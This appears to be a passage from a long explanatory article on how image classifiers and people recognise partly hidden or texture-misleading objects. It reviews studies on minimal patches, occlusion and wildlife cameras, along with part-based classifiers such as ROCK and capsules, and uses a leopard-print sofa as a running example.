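*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* repeated the original search with the 33-pixel BagNet instead of people. On Ullman and colleagues' pictures, the probability it gave the right class fell by 99 percentage points at the last reduction. For a picture of glasses, it fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, also found sharp drops when they searched for the smallest patches a network could recognise.

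The 99-point drop is not directly comparable with the 71-point drop in humans, because the first is in a single network's confidence and the second is in the share of people who answer correctly. But the replies do show that a sudden drop is not unique to human vision. A sudden drop also doesn't show that a classifier checks how an animal's parts fit together, since a BagNet can't relate distant patches to each other.

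The finding that people and networks need different parts of an image has held up better. *Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026) cut down first-person videos of everyday actions. People still recognised the actions well after the first reduction but did much worse after further ones, while the AI model's accuracy declined gradually.

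Networks can often recognise an image from small pieces of it, even when it has little texture. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks…* found that networks trained on sketches relied mostly on features covering no more than 4 or 5 percent of the picture. A network could therefore recognise a leopard from a small visible part, but the features it uses may not belong to the leopard.

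### Confident answers from scattered pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the fewest pixels that keep a network confident. They use "overinterpretation" for cases in which a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. Their program chooses the pixels as follows:

1. It records the class that the network gives to the whole picture.
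2. It blanks out each pixel in turn, by setting it to the average colour of the training pictures, and measures how far the probability of that class falls.
3. It permanently removes the pixel whose loss matters least, and repeats the second step with the pixels that remain.
4. The pixels that survive longest are the most important. The program looks for a small set of them that keeps the probability above a chosen level, such as 99 percent.

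A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the full procedure takes about 525,000 runs of the network. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels would take about 1.3 billion, so the researchers instead used the network's gradient to estimate the effect of every pixel at once, and removed many pixels at a time.

On CIFAR-10, the networks reached 99 percent confidence from less than 5 percent of a picture on average. The next table gives their accuracy, in percent, on whole pictures and on pictures reduced to 5 percent of their pixels. The last two columns are for new networks trained only on the reduced pictures.

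| Design | Whole pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network, selected 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

Four people who classified 100 of the pictures from the selected pixels were right 19.2 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent expected from guessing. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns that help classify new photographs.

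The way the pixels were selected may explain part of this result, though. The program keeps pixels according to the first network's answer, so their positions can reveal that answer, and a new network could learn to use them. The selected pixels also worked poorly for other networks trained on whole pictures. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8 percent accuracy, but a second ResNet18 reached only 25.8 percent on them. The positions of random pixels can't reveal an answer, so the roughly 50 percent in the last column is safer evidence that a few scattered pixels carry a lot of information about the class.

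On ImageNet, the convolutional network Inception v3 needed an average of 9 percent of a picture's pixels to reach 90 percent confidence. These pixels were often near the border, away from the object. For a pizza, they followed the plate and table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo. The network could therefore label the picture "giant panda" with most of the panda missing. Its confidence alone doesn't show that bamboo is strong evidence for a panda, because a softmax can give high confidence to weak evidence.

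Tests with partly hidden animals are hard to interpret because a network that correctly labels a leopard with its head behind a tree may have recognised the flank or responded to the tree.

Carter and colleagues found two partial remedies for overinterpretation, in which a network classifies an image confidently from pixels that mean nothing to people. Averaging the predictions of several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer, because each network relied on different pixels. Randomly removing a fifth of the pixels during training and testing had a similar effect, and it raised accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures by about 5 to 6 percentage points. An adversarially trained network still overinterpreted images.

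### Covering part of the object

Occlusion studies cover part of an object and measure how many pictures a classifier still gets right. In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) pasted two to four unrelated objects, such as animals and furniture, over photographs of five kinds of vehicle. The pasted objects covered between 60 and 80 percent of the vehicle in 77 percent of the 500 pictures. The networks had trained only on uncovered vehicles.

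| | Uncovered (%) | Covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 93.3 |
| VGG16 | 94.7 | 62.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1 | 54.0 |
| AlexNet | 89.8 | 50.0 |
| Voting by parts | 92.9 | 67.0 |

The last row gives the results for a program that detects parts such as wheels and licence plates and counts them as votes for a vehicle according to their positions. It did better than the ordinary networks but much worse than people.

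The human accuracy figure is too high. The 25 participants typed any name they liked, without knowing the five categories, and the researchers excluded 5,359 answers that fitted no category or more than one. Counting all of these as errors lowers human accuracy to about 73 percent, which is probably too low for a fair comparison because the networks only had to choose among five vehicles. The true human advantage over the part-voting program is therefore between 6 and 26 points.

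In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) reported a much larger difference between types of network. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 196 squares and blacked out some of the squares at random. With half the squares black, ResNet-50 was right 0.1 percent of the time, while DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, was right 70 percent. DeiT-B, a larger transformer, was still right 37 percent of the time with nine tenths of the squares black.

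ResNet-50 scored the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Lost information can't easily explain this, because a BagNet that sees only separate patches 9 pixels wide gets 41 percent of ordinary photographs right, and each remaining square in this test was 16 pixels wide. The black squares more likely disrupted the network by adding strong false edges all over the picture. The squares also matched the patches that the transformers divide a picture into, so each patch was either intact or entirely black.

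In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) drew horizontal stripes across 80 ImageNet pictures, covering about half of each. The stripes were black or took their colour from the object or the scene behind it. Older convolutional networks did worst with black stripes and best with scene-coloured ones. By contrast, 165 people judging whether two briefly shown pictures contained the same kind of object were right 93.0 percent of the time without stripes, 87.4 percent with black stripes and 85.5 percent with scene-coloured ones. The difference between the two colours is small, but it suggests that black patches exaggerate how badly older networks cope when leaves or grass, which share the scene's colours, hide part of an animal.

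### Naturally hidden animals

In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) tested recognition of objects partly hidden by other real things. They took frames from videos of 23 classes, including tigers, zebras and parrots, and fine-tuned ImageNet networks on the unobstructed frames. Twenty people also classified some of the test images, and the researchers excluded the two who did worst. The table gives accuracy in percent. For networks trained with several recipes, it shows the recipe that did best on the most heavily hidden objects.

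| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 88.6 | 83.2 | 73.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 67.4 | 66.3 | 61.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 69.6 | 58.7 |
| VGG-16 | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 |

The best transformer came within 3 points of people on the most hidden objects. With only 184 pictures at each level, a gap of that size could be chance. ResNet-50 did much worse, but it was already far behind when nothing was hidden. Hiding more than half of the object lowered ResNet-50's score by about 17 points, Swin-B's by 17 and people's by 15. The large difference between ResNet-50 and transformers in the black-square test therefore mostly disappears with real obstructions.

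*Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) proposes a design for recognising partly hidden objects. A model of this kind came last in this comparison and scored 44.0 percent on the most hidden objects.

Fences and foliage are a harder case because they break the animal into many small visible pieces. Kassaw and colleagues imitated them with lines, grids and small squares, and found that these could impair networks, especially convolutional ones, much more than people. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) found a similar weakness in models trained on captioned images. It scored how well accuracy held up as more of a vehicle was hidden. The largest version of Perception Encoder scored about 70 percent under scattered snow and rain and 79 to 84 percent under larger solid shapes. It averaged 77 percent, compared with 56 percent for a version with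 a twentieth of the parameters.

Video can sometimes avoid the problem, because a moving animal shows different parts of its body through the gaps in the leaves. *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (2026) reconstructs the hidden object from a sequence of frames, and reports that CLIP classifies the object more reliably from the reconstruction than from an obstructed frame.

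### What wildlife cameras show

Wildlife cameras take a picture whenever something moves in front of them, so many of the animals are partly out of the frame. In *Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife*, Miao, Gaynor and colleagues (2019) trained a VGG-16 on pictures from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. They had 111,467 pictures of 20 species and kept a tenth for testing. The network's accuracy on the test pictures was 87.5 percent overall, ranging from 95.2 percent for civets to 54.3 percent for reedbuck, a plain brown antelope.

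The researchers then used a method that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the classifier's answer. The highlighted areas were mainly faces and tails for baboons, and the stripes and spots on the body for nyala, an antelope with white markings. For impala, they included the horns, the black streaks on the rump and some black spots between the hind legs and the belly, which the researchers had not been using themselves. The highlighted areas overlapped considerably with the features that people used, with an average score of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1.

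Several of these features remain visible when the head is hidden. A network that recognises nyala by their stripes can identify one whose head is outside the frame. Miao and colleagues found that pictures showing only part of an animal caused errors, but their examples were reedbuck, which have no such markings. The network labelled 12 percent of reedbuck pictures as impala and another 12 percent as bushbuck. Other causes of error were distance, overexposure and a second species in the picture.

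Highlighted pixels are only indirect evidence, because nobody painted out the nyala's stripes to see whether the network's classification changed. Some of the most informative features were not on the animals. The most informative filter for porcupines responded to palm plants, and the second most informative responded to quills. Miao and colleagues divided their pictures at random, so the same camera could supply both training and test pictures. A network could therefore score well by learning which species visited which camera.

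In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested networks at camera locations that had supplied no training pictures. The error rate rose from about 19 percent at familiar locations to 41 percent at new ones. Cropping each picture to the box around the animal removed most of the background and lowered these rates to about 8 and 20 percent, but the rate at new locations was still more than twice the rate at familiar ones. New locations also differ in lighting, distance and camera angle, so not all of the increase comes from reliance on background.

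A fair test of whether a network can recognise partly hidden animals would therefore use new locations and include the same scenes without the animal. If the network labels a clump of palms "porcupine" when no porcupine is there, it should get no credit for recognising one behind the same palms.

### Animals with an extra leg

The proposed second look assumes that a program can form a guess and then check it against the picture without being biased by it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that leading models of the time, which handled both pictures and text, were bad at this. They asked the models to count things in altered pictures of familiar subjects, such as a bird with three legs or a normally four-legged mammal with five. Average accuracy was about 17 percent over seven kinds of picture, and only about 2 percent on the animals. The models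 could count the legs in the unaltered pictures, and their wrong answers on the altered ones were mostly the usual number.

The models apparently recognised the animal and then gave its usual number of legs. A part check that works this way is useless, because it would confirm any first guess. If the program first labelled the sofa a leopard, it would then report a head and four paws. The result is a good reason to make a program find parts before it settles on an animal, or at least without using its guess. However, an extra leg may be harder to notice than a missing head, and the makers of these models have since released newer ones.

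### Flank, sofa and hidden head

A missing part counts against an animal only if the part ought to be visible. In the earlier rough illustration, a leopard print on its own favoured a cat over a couch by 3,900 to 1. Suppose that a program looks for a head, paws and a tail, and never finds one on a sofa. With an unobstructed leopard, it fails to find each of them in one picture out of 50, independently of the others. All three are then missing for one leopard in 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000. These figures are invented, but they show how the same coat can lead to different answers:

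| Picture | Parts missing from places in view | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Spotted flank filling the frame | None | 3,900 to 1 for a cat |
| Spotted sofa in full view | Head, paws, tail | 32 to 1 for a couch |
| Leopard with its head behind a tree | None | More than 3,900 to 1 for a cat |

When an image shows only the flank, a good classifier should output "leopard" if the rosettes are clear enough to rule out a jaguar, but its confidence should depend on the image's source. Almost nothing else photographed by a wildlife camera has that coat, whereas the same patch in a furniture catalogue is probably upholstery. If nothing in the image indicates its source and neither hair nor weave is visible, the classifier should report that the image could show either a leopard or a leopard print.

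The classifier should label the sofa "couch", and also mention the leopard print if it can give more than one label. This depends heavily on how well it finds parts. If it missed each of the three visible parts in one picture out of five, it would miss all three for one leopard in 125, and the odds would again favour a cat by 31 to 1.

When a tree hides the leopard's head, the program should still answer "leopard" with nearly the same confidence as for the whole animal, because the paws and tail add to the evidence from the coat. To classify both this picture and the sofa correctly, the program has to distinguish a hidden head from an absent one, for example by detecting that the tree trunk crosses the body where the neck should begin.

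## Classifiers trained on labelled parts

A program can tell a hidden head from an absent one only if it looks for heads. Most of the networks discussed so far map pixels directly to a class, and their output doesn't show whether they found a head. Khurshudov concluded that a good classifier must find an animal's parts and understand how they fit together. Researchers have since built classifiers close to this description by training them on photographs in which people had outlined each part.

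### An older theory of recognition by parts

Biederman's *Recognition-by-Components* (1987) proposed that people recognise objects in much this way. In his theory, a person splits an object where its outline turns sharply inwards, such as at the neck, and matches each piece to one of about 36 simple volumes called geons, which include blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. The person then identifies the object from its geons and their arrangement. People detect geons from edges rather than surface patterns, so a printed cover shouldn't make a sofa look like a cat.

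The joins between parts seem to matter a lot. Macmillan's *Support for Biederman’s recognition-by-components theory*, a textbook figure adapted from Biederman's paper, shows line drawings with some lines missing. People recognised the objects when the remaining lines showed how neighbouring parts connect, but not when those connections were gone.

*Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2013) applies a related idea to photographs. It describes a system that represents an object by small templates for its parts and limits on where each part can lie. The system was among the best at finding objects in cluttered pictures until deep networks became more accurate, and most researchers then lost interest in parts.

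### How ROCK classifies a picture

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, returned to parts with a classifier called ROCK. It combines a modern network, which finds the parts, with rules written by people about which parts should touch. It classifies a picture as follows:

1. A part segmentation network divides the picture into a grid of 28 by 28 cells. For each cell, it gives a probability to every part of every class, such as "bird head" or "cat torso", and to the background. The probabilities in a cell add up to 1.
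2. The program then considers one class at a time. For "leopard", it leaves a cell empty if the background is at least as probable as all the leopard parts together. Otherwise it gives the cell the most probable leopard part.
3. For each part, it keeps the largest connected region and discards the rest as likely mistakes.
4. It checks the linkage rules for the class. Each rule names two parts that should touch, such as head and torso, and it matches if their two regions join into one.
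5. Each matching rule gets a confidence, P. This is the sum of the part probabilities over all the cells in the two regions.
6. The program combines the rules into a score for the class, and the class with the highest score wins.

The score is a weighted average in which rules that don't match count as zero:

score = sum over matching rules of (N × P) ÷ sum over all rules for the class of N

Here N is the number of times the two parts touch in the training pictures, so a link between parts that rarely touch in them has little weight.

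Unlike Biederman's geons, ROCK's parts are specific to a class, which matters for the sofa. A geon such as a cylinder can be a leopard's leg or the arm of a sofa, depending only on how the parts are arranged. A part in ROCK is "leopard body" or "bird head", so the segmentation network has already assigned a class before any rule applies. In ROCK's largest test, the rules were also the same for all four-legged animals, including leopards and cheetahs. Only the segmentation network could tell those two apart, and the coat is the obvious cue for it to use.

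### The sofa, the flank and the hidden head

Suppose "leopard" has three rules. In an invented set of training pictures, the head touches the body 90 times, a foot 80 times and the tail 30 times, so the three N values add up to 200.

In photographs of real leopards, the network gives the correct leopard part a probability of 0.9 in every cell the animal covers. The whole leopard's body covers 200 cells, its head 40, its tail 20 and its largest foot 10.

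The sofa covers 300 cells, of which the back has 120, the seat 100 and the base 80. Because of the print, the network wrongly favours "leopard body" in every cell, giving it 0.6, couch parts 0.3 and the background 0.1. "Couch" has two rules of equal weight: the back touches the seat, and the seat touches the base.

| Picture | Leopard rules that match | Leopard score | Couch score |
|---|---|---|---|
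| Whole leopard | All three | 202.5 | 0 |
| Leopard with its head behind a tree | Foot and tail | 105.3 | 0 |
| Spotted flank filling the frame | None | 0 | 0 |
| Sofa, all of the cover labelled "body" | None | 0 | 60 |
| Sofa, one cushion labelled "head" | Head | 81 | 60 |

For the leopard with the hidden head, the foot rule has a confidence of 0.9 × (200 + 10) = 189 and the tail rule has a confidence of 0.9 × (200 + 20) = 198, so the score is (80 × 189 + 30 × 198) ÷ 200 = 105.3. ROCK classifies this picture correctly but does not account for the tree, so the score would fall by the same amount if the leopard had no head.

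When the network labels the whole cover "body", the linkage rules prevent the sofa from being classified as a leopard. The network assigns leopard twice the probability of couch in every cell, so adding up the probabilities would give "leopard" 180 and "couch" 90. But a body on its own matches no linkage rule, so "leopard" scores zero.

For the same reason, ROCK can't classify the flank. The network assigns "leopard body" a probability of 90 percent in every cell, but no two parts touch, so every class scores zero. Li and colleagues don't specify what the program should do in this case. It could abstain or fall back on the segmentation network's probabilities, which give the right answer here. But falling back whenever no rule matched would also bring back some errors that the rules prevent, such as misclassifying a close-up of the sofa's fabric.

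The protection is fragile, because one small mistake can make all the evidence from the fabric count towards "leopard". Suppose the network labels a 40-cell cushion "leopard head" and the other 260 cells "leopard body". The head rule then has a confidence of 0.6 × 300 = 180, and the leopard's score is 90 × 180 ÷ 200 = 81, enough to beat "couch". The size of the cushion makes no difference, because the rule counts the cells of both parts. A "head" of one cell touching a "body" of 299 would also score 81. Labelling a wooden leg "foot" would raise the leopard's score nearly as much.

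Raising the minimum score for an answer wouldn't solve this, because the score grows with the area of the animal in the picture. A leopard twice as far away covers about a quarter as many cells. With its head hidden, it would score about 26, much less than the sofa with the cushion.

### What ROCK gained in tests

Li and colleagues tested ROCK mainly on two collections. One has 8,609 pictures of ten classes, including cat, bird and bus. The other has 20,509 pictures of 125 classes, mostly animals. Neither includes furniture, so the tests could not show whether ROCK would confuse a sofa with a cat.

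The researchers were mainly interested in adversarial examples, which are hard to make for ROCK with standard attacks. These attacks have to calculate how each pixel affects the score, but the calculation can't pass through a linkage rule, which either matches or doesn't. An attack may therefore fail even if the classifier is easy to fool.

The researchers therefore designed five attacks for ROCK. Four target the map of parts by pushing its cells towards random parts, the parts of another picture, the background or anything other than the right part. The fifth leaves out the yes-or-no test and attacks the rest of the scoring formula. The table gives accuracy in percent. The attacked pictures were changed by at most one colour step out of 255, and ROCK's figures are for whichever attack lowered its accuracy most.

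| What the classifier uses | 10 classes, unaltered | 10 classes, attacked | 125 classes, unaltered | 125 classes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 80.0 | 5.4 | 66.3 | 5.4 |
| Outlines of whole objects | 82.2 | 14.4 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| Outlines of parts, no rules | 84.8 | 19.4 | 69.8 | 8.8 |
| Parts and unweighted rules | 81.1 | 27.5 | 66.5 | 10.7 |
| Full ROCK | 80.7 | 28.2 | 66.7 | 10.7 |

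Part labels helped on both kinds of picture. Adding the rules made the classifier more robust but lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs by three to four points, which cancelled roughly the whole gain from the part labels. The researchers suggest that accuracy fell because the network was trained without the rules. Photographs like the one of the flank, in which no two parts visibly touch, probably also contributed.

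The robustness gained from the rules is also the least certain part of the result, because the rules make ROCK hard to attack, and a poorly suited attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Another attack in the paper tries many slightly altered copies of a picture to estimate which changes will help. With changes of up to eight colour steps, it left ROCK with 52.3 percent accuracy on the ten classes, whereas the specially designed attacks cut accuracy to 8.6 percent with changes of only two steps.

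Some of the gain seems to be real. An attack that uses only the classifier's final answers, and so doesn't depend on the scoring formula, left ROCK with 22.5 percent accuracy with changes of up to four steps, compared with 12.2 percent for the same network trained on class labels. After adversarial training, ROCK still did better than a ResNet-50 on the 125 classes, scoring 17.3 percent compared with 11.5 percent under a strong standard set of attacks with changes of up to eight steps.

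A test of shape bias is more relevant to the sofa. Li and colleagues used style transfer to give pictures of people the texture of dogs, then made each classifier choose between "person" and "dog". ResNet-50 chose the class that matched the shape for 22.8 percent of the pictures, and ROCK did so for 45.9 percent. ROCK also chose by shape more often than the ordinary networks on four other pairs of classes. This is a clear improvement, but ROCK still followed the texture of the dog slightly more often than the shape of the person, and its score was close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

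### A part-based classifier without written rules

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the written rules with a small network. A segmentation network first labels each pixel with a part or as background, and the small network then classifies the object from this map alone. Spots in the original picture can therefore affect the small network's output only if they change the map.

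They tried two main ways of simplifying the map for the second network. One shrinks the map for each part to a four-by-four grid, which keeps the part's rough position and shape. The other describes each part by five numbers: a score for how strongly the network detects it, two coordinates for its centre, and its vertical and horizontal spread.

Both stages train together. Training minimises

total penalty = (1 − c) × penalty for the wrong class + c × penalty for wrongly labelled pixels

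where c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the part labels count. Every step is an ordinary network calculation, so standard attacks work on this classifier, and its results are easier to trust than ROCK's.

The main dataset was PartImageNet, which has 24,095 ImageNet photographs with outlined parts. The researchers grouped its 158 classes into 11 broad ones, such as "quadruped" and "bird". Leopards and dogs are both quadrupeds, so the classifier does not have to distinguish one coat from another.

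Finding parts did not by itself protect the classifiers against attacks that changed pictures by up to eight colour steps. Without adversarial training, both versions classified more than 95 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. An attack on the segmentation network reduced that network's accuracy to below 10 percent, so the second network received almost no useful information.

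With adversarial training, the part-based classifiers did better than a ResNet-50. Sitawarin and colleagues also trained versions without the part labels, so readers can see where the gain came from. The table uses the version with the four-by-four grid.

| Classifier, with adversarial training | Unaltered pictures (%) | Attacked pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.7 | 37.7 |
| Two stages, class labels only | 76.9 | 39.6 |
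| Two stages, outlines of whole objects | 83.5 | 39.2 |
| Two stages, outlines of parts | 85.6 | 39.4 |

The two-stage classifier scored 10.9 points higher than ResNet-50 on unaltered pictures. Outlines of whole objects, which show only where the animal is, were enough for 8.8 of those points, and dividing the animal into parts added the other 2.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about which pixels belong to the object, not from information about parts such as heads and tails.

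The part labels didn't raise accuracy on attacked pictures in this table. But a classifier that is more accurate on unaltered pictures can lose more of that accuracy in exchange for robustness during adversarial training. When the researchers compared classifiers that got about 91 percent of unaltered pictures right, ResNet-50 got 7.7 percent of attacked pictures right and the version using five numbers per part got 24.1 percent.

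Another control tested whether the second network needs the parts' positions. The researchers reduced each part's map to a single number, which records how much of the picture the part covers but not where it is. Accuracy was 83.9 percent on unaltered pictures and 39.9 percent on attacked ones, the same as for the four-by-four grid with the same training settings. Finer grids didn't improve accuracy either.

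This counts against Khurshudov's proposal, because the second network did just as well by adding up the amounts of "quadruped head" and "quadruped body", much as a BagNet adds up its votes. The segmentation network may still use arrangement when it labels the parts, because its label for each pixel can depend on the surrounding area. The 11 classes are also so different that the second network may not need the parts' positions to tell them apart. A harder test would use pictures that have the right parts in the wrong places.

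Without adversarial training, the part-based classifiers were also more accurate than ResNet-50 on pictures altered in ways not designed to fool them. The better of the two versions scored 85.8 percent on pictures with noise, blur and similar damage, compared with 82.3 percent for ResNet-50. It scored 65.1 percent, compared with 58.6, on objects pasted onto backgrounds from another class, and 45.7 percent, compared with 40.6, on pictures with altered textures. These gains are modest, and the better version still misclassified more than half of the pictures with altered textures.

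### Labelling parts for all of ImageNet

The collections used in these tests are small and consist mainly of animals and vehicles. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include objects such as studio couches. The dataset has 100,000 training photographs, 100 per class, with more than 400,000 outlined parts. Fifty people spent about 8,000 hours on the outlines.

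The researchers took lists of each object's parts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked volunteers about objects that Wikidata didn't cover. They usually divided four-legged animals into head, body, foot and tail, but gave the ram a separate part for its horns. They kept the earlier PartImageNet outlines for 90 classes, including leopard and cheetah.

The researchers then trained a segmentation network on these pictures and used it to label the parts in the rest of ImageNet's training photographs. Labelling every picture by hand may not be necessary. In tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, a classifier trained on 2,000 pictures labelled by hand and 18,000 labelled by a network correctly classified 84.9 percent of unaltered pictures, compared with 85.6 percent when people had labelled all 20,000.

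Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with some small extra layers on PartImageNet++. During training, these layers predicted the map of parts from the network's internal responses at three levels of detail. Training adjusted the whole network to reduce the errors in those predictions, which encouraged it to represent parts internally. The researchers then removed the extra layers, leaving an ordinary ResNet-50 that predicts a class from pixels.

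The experiment therefore tests whether learning about parts improves a network, not whether a classifier should base its decisions on parts. The finished network has no step that checks for a head before it outputs "jaguar". The table compares the network with a ResNet-50 that had the same adversarial training but no part labels.

| Pictures | Without part labels (%) | With part labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
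| Unaltered | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| Each colour value changed by up to 4/255 | 38.1 | 39.1 |
| Each colour value changed by up to 8/255 | 12.6 | 13.6 |
| Limit on the sum of all changes | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Limit on the root of the summed squares | 21.6 | 24.3 |
| Average of the four attacks | 19.3 | 20.8 |

The gain is consistent but small, and depends on details of the training. When the researchers used the part labels at only one or two levels of detail, or removed the connections between levels, accuracy under the 4/255 attack fell to about 37 percent, below the 38.1 percent of the network with no part labels. Using only the hand-labelled pictures for part training lowered accuracy to 33.0 percent. Training with outlines of whole objects instead of parts gave 37.3 percent, so the division into parts seemed to help against this attack.

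Li and colleagues also trained a two-stage classifier like Sitawarin and colleagues' on the 1,000 classes. This is the closest existing test of part-based classification on a list that includes both jaguars and couches. The classifier scored 67.3 percent on unaltered pictures and 38.7 percent under the 4/255 attack. These scores are only 0.2 and 0.6 points above the ordinary network's, although the classifier had more than twice as many parameters. The gain on 11 broad classes was much larger.

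Results on out-of-distribution images changed even less. The next table gives accuracy in percent, with and without part labels, for networks with either ordinary or adversarial training.

| Pictures | Ordinary | Ordinary, with parts | Adversarial | Adversarial, with parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult real photographs | 6.9 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Sketches | 25.8 | 25.7 | 25.1 | 26.4 |
| Photographs repainted in artistic styles | 6.9 | 7.4 | 12.5 | 12.6 |
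| Other distortions | 53.5 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| Average | 23.3 | 23.6 | 24.6 | 25.2 |

The difficult photographs come from an improved version of ImageNet-A with 3,286 pictures, so the half-point gain with ordinary training is about 16 pictures. On the repainted photographs, the most relevant to the sofa, part labels raised accuracy by 0.5 points with ordinary training, while adversarial training alone raised it by 5.6 points. A network that has learned to outline heads and bodies apparently still depends heavily on their surface appearance.

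### A part detector can also mistake fabric for fur

Texture can also mislead the network that finds the parts, and Sitawarin and colleagues' attacks show how this might look. When an attack succeeded, the part-based classifier usually still separated the object from the background and kept the outlines of its parts, but assigned those parts to the wrong class. A leopard print could similarly lead the network, without any attack, to outline the back of a sofa correctly but label it "leopard body".

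Parts may also be harder to find than whole objects. Li and colleagues trained the same type of network to outline objects and parts in PartImageNet++, and counted an outline as correct if it overlapped enough with one a person had drawn. The best scores out of 100 were 76.1 for whole objects and 47.4 for parts. The comparison is a little unfair because many parts are small and there are more than 3,300 kinds of them, but a program that checks for parts has to find the small ones too. Khurshudov's proposal requires parts to be harder to confuse with other things than whole animals are, and these scores give no reason to assume this.

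A defender of part-based classifiers can reply that one mislabelled part is not enough to cause a misclassification. ROCK classifies a leopard-print sofa as a leopard only if the network finds two different leopard parts that touch. Suppose the network labels the cover "body" on half of these sofas, and independently finds a false head or foot on one in 20. Only one sofa in 40 would then meet this condition.

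But the two mistakes probably aren't independent. A leopard's head and feet are also spotted, so a network that mistakes the cover for a body is more likely to mistake a cushion in the same print for a head. If it did so for a quarter of the sofas with a false body, one sofa in eight would pass. Checking for parts works best when each part has a feature the fabric lacks, such as eyes or claws. The ROCK researchers made little use of such features for cats. In the ten-class collection, they merged the tail with the torso and dropped eyes, ears and noses as separate parts because such small parts often had poor or too few labels.

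Part labels could help in another way if the training set included misleading prints, such as leopard-print couches. A class label only identifies the whole picture as a couch. With part labels, training would penalise the network at every pixel of the cover that it labelled "leopard body". This might teach it to distinguish fabric from fur with fewer pictures, but none of the three papers on labelled parts tested patterned furniture. A test could compare a two-stage classifier trained on PartImageNet++ with an ordinary ResNet-50, both on such furniture and on photographs of partly visible leopards.

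### Objects without clear parts

Li and colleagues acknowledge that ROCK can't handle a basketball, which has no parts in the way that a bird does. No linkage rule can match without two parts that could touch, so a basketball would always score zero. They suggest treating the curved lines on the ball as parts. This would work, but the lines are a surface pattern, so a classifier that relied on them might also mistake a cushion printed with the same lines for a basketball.

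PartImageNet++ allows an object to have only one part. For a flatworm, the outlined part is the whole animal. The label still gives the network the flatworm's location, which accounted for most of the benefit in Sitawarin and colleagues' controls, but with only one part, a classifier can't check one part against another. The same difficulty arises when a photograph shows only some of an object's parts. About 46 percent of the pictures in PartImageNet++ have just one or two outlined parts, so a rule requiring at least three would reject them.

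The spotted cats present the opposite difficulty, because they all have the same parts in the same arrangement. Biederman argued that recognition by components is people's preferred method, and that a secondary process handles objects whose geons don't distinguish them. A classifier could likewise use the head, feet and tail to decide whether there is a cat in the picture, and then use the rosettes to decide which kind of cat it is.

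## Classifiers that learn their own parts

Outlining parts by hand is slow, and the network trained on PartImageNet++ still depended heavily on surface appearance. Other researchers have built part structure into the classifier itself, which learns the parts during training from only class labels or simple attribute labels such as "wing colour". This avoids most of the labelling, but because the labels don't mark where the head is, for example, the units meant to represent parts may respond to something else.

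### Hinton's complaint about pooling

*Transforming Auto-encoders* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang, 2011) introduced capsules, the alternative that Khurshudov pointed to. Hinton and his colleagues objected that repeated pooling in a convolutional network makes the positions of high-level features imprecise. The network can still detect a nose and a mouth, but it can't compute their exact spatial relationship, which is needed to tell one person's face from another's. This objection is narrower than Khurshudov's, because recognizing that a sofa has no head doesn't require that much precision. In his lecture slides *Taking Inverse Graphics Seriously* (2013), Hinton called convolutional networks "doomed" partly for this reason, a year after he had helped to build AlexNet.

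A capsule is a small group of units that gives the probability that a part is present and the part's pose, meaning its position, size and orientation. The network predicts the pose of the whole from the pose of each part. If the predictions from several parts agree, the whole is probably present.

Suppose a leopard's head is at position (20, 40), measured from the top left of the picture, and the network has learned that the centre of the body lies 30 units to the right of the head and 10 below it. The head's position then predicts a body centre at (50, 50). If the tail is at (85, 45) and the centre normally lies 35 units to the left of it and 5 below, the tail's position also predicts (50, 50). If someone cuts out the tail and pastes it at (20, 80), its position predicts (−15, 85), and the two predictions no longer match.

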